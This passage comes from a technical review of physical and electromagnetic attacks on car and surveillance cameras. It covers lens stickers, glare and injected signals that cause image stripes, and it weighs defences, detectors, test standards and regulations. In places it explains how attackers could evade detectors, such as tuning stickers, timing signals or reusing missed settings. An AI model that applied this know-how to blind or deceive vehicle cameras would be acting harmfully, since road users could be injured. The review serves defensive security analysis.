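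Even if the dirt detector correctly detected the sticker, the car would probably treat it as light dust. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could also design the sticker to avoid detection by adding a term to the loss function that Zolfi and colleagues used.

### Detecting a covered or blinded lens

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a simple detector for surveillance camera lenses that people cover on purpose. It keeps running averages of the brightness and texture (the average difference between neighbouring pixels) of recent clean frames. In the main test, it reported a covered lens if texture fell below 45% of its running average and brightness shifted by between 20 and 45 levels out of 255, within set limits. The detector excludes frames that raise an alarm, so a cover left on the lens can't gradually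 shift the averages.

Ma and colleagues state at the outset that the detector isn't meant for faint or partial covers. On a public surveillance video dataset, it detected 66.7% of the covered-lens cases it was designed for and 1.6% of the others. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of other public video, which is encouraging. But if false alarms occur at random, that result is still compatible with a rate of one every three hours.

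This detector would almost certainly miss a lens sticker. The sticker's eight ovals leave at least 60% of the scene's contrast, so texture could not fall to 45% even if they covered the whole picture. A sticker already on the lens when the camera starts would also become part of the clean average, and the detector's start-up check flags only a picture that is almost black or almost featureless.

The detector can also miss glare that covers only part of the picture. If a tenth of the picture jumps from a brightness of 100 to 255, the average rises by only 15.5 levels, but the detector's main rule for sudden changes requires a change of more than 80. Ma and colleagues set such thresholds high because lights switching on and off would otherwise cause false alarms. Counting saturated pixels would detect a small patch of glare more reliably, but it can't distinguish a laser from low sun.

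### Looking for marks that stay in place

A sticker's marks stay at the same position in the frame while the scene moves, so software can look for them by comparing many frames. The blending formula for printed dots predicts what it would find. The dot's own colour $\gamma$ doesn't change, so only the part of the light that comes from the scene varies over time. If $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation of a pixel's brightness across many frames, then

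$$\text{sd}(\pi(x)) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{sd}(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the dot's opacity at that pixel. If clean pixels nearby vary by 50 levels, a pixel under a dot with an opacity of 0.3 varies by only 35. This works even if the dot's colour matches the average colour of the scene, which would hide it from a check of average brightness alone.

The check needs a moving camera and many different scenes. A fixed surveillance camera records the same scene all day, so its software would have to compare the picture with one taken at installation. Scratches are harder to find because they hardly affect the picture without a bright, compact light. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of check against designed stickers.

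Dust reduces the variation in the same way, so the check can detect a mark but not identify its cause. Cleaning helps to tell dust from a glued film, since dust usually comes off and the film doesn't. However, automatic cleaning systems mostly deal with water. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes drops off the lens, but the device needs its own power supply and control boards and serves only one camera. Water-repellent sprays work only temporarily. If a mark remains after cleaning, someone has to inspect the lens, preferably someone other than the mechanic who last had access to it.

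The system can also compare cameras whose views overlap. If one camera detects a stop sign and its neighbour repeatedly doesn't, at least one is wrong. The system then needs a third camera, another type of sensor or a check for fixed marks to decide which to trust. A dishonest supplier could defeat the comparison by putting the same film on every camera, because the cameras would all make similar mistakes.

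### What a car should do when it can't trust a camera

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, tests whether driver-assistance systems respond to a blocked camera. Under its *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, testers fix dark, opaque material to the windscreen to cover all or half of the camera's view within two seconds. A system should not keep running with reduced ability, and the driver should know why it has become unavailable. The method doesn't include translucent films or strong light, so a car can pass without being able to detect either.

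Even ordinary glare and dust can be hard to detect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Teslas with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system. In the crashes that the US regulator had examined, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the cameras.

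NHTSA has since moved the case to a more detailed stage, which covers 3.2 million vehicles according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility, alert the driver and disengage. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres during each second of delay.

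A car that detects a problem with its camera can slow down, rely on its other sensors or ask the driver to take over. A self-driving car may have to stop at the roadside. But Petit and colleagues list forcing such a stop as a possible aim of an attack, and if a car stops too readily, anyone with a bright lamp can force it to halt. The car could reduce this risk by responding in stages, for example by slowing down for brief glare and stopping only if the fault persisted and its other sensors could not make up for it.

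### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles in the countries that apply it. A carmaker must meet these rules to obtain type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model. It needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity from development until the last vehicles of that type leave the road, and the certificate lasts no more than three years. For each type, the carmaker must assess the risks, protect against them and test the protections. It must also be able to detect attacks, provide data for investigating them and report on its monitoring at least once a year.

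The regulation's list of threats includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", the replacement of sensors with unauthorised ones, and the manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox. The list doesn't mention cameras, lenses or blinding light.

Even so, a sticker or laser probably falls within these rules. The magnet, like the sticker, changes what a sensor measures without altering its electronics, and makers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list. A maker might object that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", a phrase that does not fit a sticker on a lens well.

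The protections listed in the regulation don't suit optical attacks well. It calls for security controls on systems with remote access to counter interference with sensors, and measures against unauthorised access to counter manipulated hardware. Neither would stop a laser aimed from another car. Elsewhere, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, which suits cameras better. If a listed protection isn't sufficient, the maker has to find another.

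Carmakers must also identify risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to the suppliers concerned, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. These risks could include a worker putting a film on cameras before delivery. In April 2026, the UK proposed changes to the regulation's list of threats, but the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) mentions false messages, malicious software and unauthorised access, not cameras. The regulation therefore leaves each maker, and the authority that approves its vehicles, to decide how well a car must cope with a blinded or altered camera.

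## Electrical protection and detection of injected signals

Optical protection can't stop electromagnetic injection, because the false voltage arises in the wiring behind the lens. Engineers can protect wiring with methods they developed to stop devices from accidentally interfering with each other. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of electromagnetic attacks, counts more than 70 attack papers since 2013, most of which mention these protections only briefly.

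### Shields, cables, filters and paired wires

A shield is a conductive casing or wrapping that reflects or absorbs radio waves. Jiang and colleagues write that shielding the image data line is the first and most effective step against GlitchHiker, but they did not test a shielded line. They also found the shielding in ordinary cameras less effective than expected. The openings a camera needs for its lens and cables can also let interference in.

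*SoK* gives shielding its lowest rating for robustness because an attacker can overcome it with more power. That rating seems harsh where the attacker has only a small hidden device. A shield that weakens interference by 40 decibels lets through one ten-thousandth of the power, so an attacker who needed 3 watts without the shield would need 30 kilowatts with it. If the transmitter stayed at 3 watts, its range would shrink from 30 centimetres to 3 millimetres, assuming the signal's power falls with the square of distance.

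Shorter cables usually pick up less interference, but not always. In their 2026 tests, Zhang and colleagues found stronger effects with 30- and 75-centimetre cables than with a 1-metre cable. Resonance is the likely reason, since a wire's resonant frequencies depend partly on its length.

Optical fibre avoids the problem by carrying the data as light. *SoK* rates it as highly robust but expensive to add to an existing design. It would protect only the data link, because the sensor's circuits and power supply would still be electrical.

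A low-pass filter removes signals that alternate faster than a circuit needs. It works well on a supply wire, which should carry a steady voltage, although interference on the ground wire can bypass it. It works less well on a fast data link, because the image data also alternates quickly and filtering out interference at the same frequencies would damage the data. According to *SoK*, even a short piece of wire can make an expensive filter ineffective.

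MIPI CSI-2 links already use differential signalling, which sends each signal over a pair of wires so that interference affecting both equally cancels out. GlitchHiker still worked because the two wires picked up unequal amounts. Twisting the wires together makes these amounts more equal, because each wire is closer to the source in turn. *SoK* rates this kind of protection as only moderately robust.

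Designers could also make it harder for attackers to place a stripe by weakening the camera's electromagnetic emissions, which attackers use to time their signals, or by making the camera's timing less predictable. *SoK* classes this as downgrading an attack, because the attacker can still disrupt the picture. It would probably help most against targeted attacks, since the stripes in GlitchHiker's main tests varied in position and width and still caused errors in most pictures.

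### Why passing an immunity test is not enough

Carmakers already test their vehicles' resistance to interference. UN Regulation No. 10 sets the electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) rules for vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. The main test methods are ISO 11451 for whole vehicles and ISO 11452 for components. Engineers expose the equipment to radio waves or induce currents in its wiring. ISO 7637 covers brief disturbances on supply wires.

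These tests show whether a car keeps working near ordinary sources of interference, such as broadcast transmitters and phones. An attacker may be able to put a transmitter much closer to the camera. Regulation No. 10 uses a field of about 30 volts per metre for most of its whole-vehicle radio test. By the standard formula for a simple antenna, a 3-watt transmitter produces about 10 volts per metre at 1 metre, but about 190 at 5 centimetres. The second figure is only a rough guide because the formula is unreliable that close to an antenna.

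A test engineer steps through a range of frequencies with standard signals, whereas an attacker can look for the frequency that affects a particular camera most and time the signal to match its frames. A car can also pass the test if its functions keep working, and a few lost image rows might not stop any of them.

*SoK* argues that these attacks can succeed even on devices with good EMC design, because such design balances protection against cost, size and performance. This leaves some parts of a circuit less protected, and attackers exploit those parts. The GlitchHiker attack worked on all five sealed consumer products that Jiang and colleagues tested. Products on general sale normally have to meet EMC rules, so this is good evidence that ordinary compliance isn't enough to prevent these attacks.

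It is weaker evidence about cars, because automotive tests are generally stricter than those for consumer goods. None of the researchers who attacked CMOS cameras tested a driving camera that a carmaker had qualified under the automotive standards, so how well such cameras resist deliberate injection is unknown.

### An error check reveals damage but doesn't undo it

If interference reaches the data link despite these protections, a checksum can reveal corrupted data. The sensor calculates a checksum from each row of pixel values and sends it with the row. The receiver recalculates the checksum and compares the two.

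Suppose the checksum were the sum of the values, which is much cruder than a real one. Three pixels with values of 50, 140 and 50 would have a checksum of 240. If interference flips one bit and turns the 140 into 12, the receiver calculates 112 and the check fails. The failure doesn't show which value changed or what it was before, because many sets of values add up to 240.

An error-correcting code carries enough extra information to repair small errors. The Raspberry Pi's receiver supports both kinds of check, but it discarded rows during GlitchHiker because they had errors it couldn't correct. A sudden run of failed checks could at least warn of an attack, although a loose cable might cause the same failures.

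Neither check helps against interference inside the sensor. Zhang and colleagues report that one such case, the interference that causes the rainbow bands, did not trigger conventional integrity checks.

### Keeping a missing row's place

The receiver could prevent GlitchHiker's coloured stripes if, when a row fails its check, it skipped that row's place in memory instead of storing the next row there.

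The table applies this to the green hedge from the earlier example, showing the first two pixels of each row when row 2 is missing. In the last column, the receiver keeps the other rows in their correct positions and fills the gap with a copy of row 4, which has the same colour filters as row 2.

| Position | Correct values | Gap closed | Place kept, row 4 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue 50, green 140 | 50, 140 | 50, 140 |
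| 2 | Green 140, red 60 | 50, 140 | 140, 60 |
| 3 | Blue 50, green 140 | 140, 60 | 50, 140 |
| 4 | Green 140, red 60 | 50, 140 | 140, 60 |
| 5 | Blue 50, green 140 | 140, 60 | 50, 140 |
| 6 | Green 140, red 60 | Old data | 140, 60 |

Closing the gap gives rows 2 to 5 the wrong colours, but all the colours are right if the missing row's place is kept. Copying row 3 instead would leave a thin line of false colour, because its filters differ from those of the missing row. A real scene is less uniform than this hedge, so the copied row would lose some fine detail.

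Keeping a lost row's place also stops rows from an earlier frame from filling the bottom of the picture. This works only if the receiver detects that a row is missing. If interference damages a packet so badly that the receiver doesn't recognise it, the receiver needs row numbers or precise timing to find the gap.

In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the harm from an electromagnetic signal injection attack (ESIA) comes from the false colours. They used software to remove up to 76 rows from each of 495 ImageNet photographs, once with the resulting colour stripes and once without, and measured the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 classifier in each case.

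The stripes accounted for about 74% of the lost accuracy and the missing rows for the rest. Keeping the colours right would therefore prevent about 15 points of a 20-percentage-point drop. The estimate comes from simulated attacks on one classifier, so the share could differ for a detector that has to find small objects.

Kang and colleagues also tried to repair the picture by replacing each missing pixel with the median, or middle value, of the pixels in the 3-by-3 square around it. For example, if the pixels above a gap have brightnesses of 100, 102 and 104 and those below have 110, 111 and 113, the median is 107. This restored some of the accuracy after moderate losses but helped less as more rows went missing. Because the repair only estimates missing pixels from their neighbors, it could not bring back a distant traffic light that occupied only the missing rows.

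### The defence tested with GlitchHiker

Jiang and colleagues reported the weakness to the camera makers and the MIPI Alliance. They recommend shielding the line and following the alliance's advice on handling errors, but the only defence they tested was a method for detecting stripes.

One detection method measures the colour difference between two pictures on a scale designed to match human perception. The test used six groups of images, each with 30 normal pictures and 30 taken during an attack. In one group, the difference averaged 1.12 for the normal pictures and reached 3.97 during the attack.

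These figures compare an average with a maximum, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many attacks the method would detect or how many false alarms it would raise. Detection would be harder with a moving camera, because the colours also change when, for example, a red lorry drives into view.

### Measuring pixels that should stay dark

The detector that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 avoids this problem by using optically black pixels, which no light from the scene can reach. They got the idea by chance, when bright and coloured spots appeared in dark parts of the picture during their experimental attacks.

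The basic rule compares each black pixel's value $K$ with a threshold $\theta$ and raises an alarm if $K > \theta$. Without an attack, $K$ is only noise. Let $N(x)$ be the share of normal readings at or below $x$, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of false alarms that the designer will accept. The threshold is then

$$\theta = N^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, one normal reading in a thousand exceeds the threshold. Zhang and colleagues print $\epsilon$ where the formula should have $1-\epsilon$. With a small $\epsilon$, their version would put the threshold below almost every normal reading and cause constant alarms.

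The choice of $\epsilon$ has to account for the number of readings per frame. With 16 black pixels in each of 1,944 rows, a frame has 31,104 readings. At one false alarm per thousand readings, about 31 normal readings per frame would exceed the threshold. To limit false alarms to one frame in a hundred, $\epsilon$ would have to be about three in ten million, assuming the readings are independent.

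Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the detector. The first compares raw values with a threshold. The second uses the standard deviation of the black pixels' values in a frame, which averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it.

They report two measures of accuracy. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames the detector misses equals the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. The table gives the results for the second version.

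| Sensor | Black pixels per row | Threshold | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 3.026 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.596 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 5.829 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 4.729 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The calculation takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, or about 0.4% of the time between frames at 30 frames a second. A neural network tested for comparison took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, too slow for video at that rate. The network made no errors, but its test may have been too easy. The researchers cut 100 slices from each of 90 images before dividing the slices into training and test sets, so slices from the same image could have ended up in both.

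### How far the results can be trusted

Most camera makers don't give users access to the real black pixels, so Zhang and colleagues covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and used those instead. This substitute is reasonable because the two kinds of pixel differ only in their light shield. But real black pixels sit at particular places on the chip, where interference may have a stronger or weaker effect. Two unnamed companies confirmed that makers could add the detector to their products, but that doesn't show how well it would work with real black pixels.

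Even with these low equal error rates, false alarms would be frequent because a camera takes many pictures. At a rate of 0.027, a camera recording 30 normal frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. The best of the four sensors would raise one about every four seconds. The designer could raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or require several suspicious frames in a row. If errors were independent between frames, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms at the 0.027 rate to about one every half hour.

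Zhang and colleagues make a much bolder claim about missed attacks. If the detector misses 2.7% of attacked frames, they calculate the chance of missing 30 in a row as

$$0.027^{30} \approx 8.7\times 10^{-48}$$

This treats each frame as independent, but an attacker can send the same signal to the same camera for all 30 frames. Suppose the detector always misses 2.7% of attack settings and always detects the others. An attacker who chose a setting at random would then have a 2.7% chance of evading it for the whole second, and one who had found a missed setting on a similar camera would evade it every time. Some settings disturbed the black pixels much less than others while still producing stripes. The researchers varied the settings systematically but did not test an attacker who was trying to avoid detection.

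They make a similar argument about rows. If an attack raises a black pixel's value by $\delta$ and affects $r$ rows, the chance of evading the threshold is

$$\left[N(\theta-\delta)\right]^r$$

The chance that an attack escapes detection falls as $r$ grows, though sometimes slowly. If each row has a 90% chance of escaping detection, an attack on 100 rows is almost always caught, but if the chance is 99.99%, the attack escapes 99% of the time.

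Brief attacks may be harder to detect. The bursts in GlitchHiker's main tests were more than 60 times shorter than the shortest signal Zhang and colleagues used, so they would disturb far fewer rows. If a burst affects only the data link, the receiver may discard the damaged rows, including their black pixels, and the remaining black pixels would look normal. A camera would benefit from using both checks, because the checksum would reveal that attack and black pixels can reveal interference inside the sensor that passes the checksum.

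The detector raised no alarm at 20 centimetres, which Zhang and colleagues count as correct because the stripes had disappeared at that distance. They also argue that the detector should work at any distance from which interference can disturb the sensor. This is plausible, especially since the black pixels reacted to weak signals that left barely visible stripes. But the tests included no successful attack from 20 centimetres or more.

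The published threshold for raw values is 21.69, yet the highest black-pixel value in a normal image averaged 50.5. If a single reading above the threshold triggers an alarm, nearly every normal frame should trigger one, which is inconsistent with the reported error rate of 2.5%. The researchers may have averaged the readings in each row before comparing them with the threshold. They have released their code and data, so another team could check.

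The researchers also chose each sensor's threshold from the same data they used to measure its accuracy, which tends to slightly overstate a detector's accuracy. The sensor's temperature made little difference between 14 and 50 °C, but a camera behind a windscreen in the sun can get hotter. They did not systematically vary the camera's gain, which amplifies noise in the dark.

### Why the method may fail on a CCD

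In a CMOS sensor, the black pixels in each row are exposed and read out together with the pixels that form the picture, so interference is likely to reach both. On a CCD, an attacker who can time the signal precisely enough to alter single pixels could pause it whenever the sensor reads a black pixel.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not apply to CCDs without further tests. It might still detect cruder attacks, such as the random noise that stopped a CCD camera from reading barcodes. That noise needed no precise timing, so it would probably have reached the black pixels as well.

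### Training a model on damaged pictures

A vision model can be trained to work despite stripes instead of detecting them. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, trained three detectors on pictures with simulated stripes. Simulation made this practical because collecting a photograph under real interference took an average of 96 seconds, while simulating one took about half a second.

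They used 700 everyday photographs for training and another 300 for testing. As a control, they also trained each detector on the same 700 photographs without stripes. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over object classes and over increasingly strict requirements for the position of each box.

| Detector | Clean pictures, before training | Stripes, before training | Stripes, trained on clean pictures | Stripes, trained on stripes |
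|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on stripes helped all three detectors, but none recovered fully. YOLOX regained a third of its lost score, and DETR slightly less. The control, training on clean pictures, matters most for Faster R-CNN. It raised that detector's score from 0.18 to 0.20, while training on stripes raised it to 0.22, so only half of the gain came from the stripes.

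The researchers did not report how the retrained detectors performed on clean pictures. This omission matters because cameras are rarely under attack, so even a small loss of everyday accuracy might outweigh the benefit. The researchers tested only on simulated stripes and acknowledge that the training may not carry over to real interference. The training also did not cover rainbow bands or noisy dots.

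A detector that tolerates stripes can still misjudge where an object is. The researchers shifted the correct boxes in their training pictures to allow for the missing rows, which taught the detector to locate objects where they appeared in the damaged picture. A driving system that estimates distance from an object's height in the frame could therefore still get the distance wrong.

According to the revised text of the simulation study, the conference version of *Anti-ESIA* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) instead deliberately discards part of the image and preserves at least about 80% of a model's original performance. That is useful if the alternative is a picture full of false colours, but if the discarded part contains a pedestrian, the model can't detect that person, even if its average performance remains high.

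Youqian Zhang led the work on the black-pixel detector and on training, and co-wrote both versions of *Anti-ESIA*. Tests by an independent team would therefore be very useful, particularly on a car's camera.

### What happens after detection

The methods differ in what they leave for the vision model to work with.

| Method | Detects, repairs or tolerates | Evidence | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
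| Checksum | Detects damage on the data link | In use; exposed damaged rows in GlitchHiker | Lost rows, false values from the sensor |
| Keeping a row's place | Tolerates the loss without false colours | Supported by simulation, not tested on a camera | Detail in the missing row |
| Median of nearby pixels | Partly repairs missing rows | Simulated attacks | Heavy losses |
| Colour difference | Detects stripes | Real interference, no detection rate | The damaged picture |
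| Black pixels | Detects interference in the sensor | Real interference, four sensors | The damaged picture |
| Discarding part of the image | Tolerates stripes | At least about 80% of performance kept | Objects in the discarded part |
| Training on stripes | Tolerates stripes | Simulated attacks | Full accuracy, other kinds of interference |

Repair is hardest when interference changes a value inside the sensor. A failed checksum identifies the damaged row, so software can estimate its contents from the rows around it. A black-pixel alarm shows that the frame is unreliable, but not which parts are false or what they should look like. The camera system may have to discard the whole frame, so an attacker who can trigger the alarm continuously could leave the system without a usable picture.
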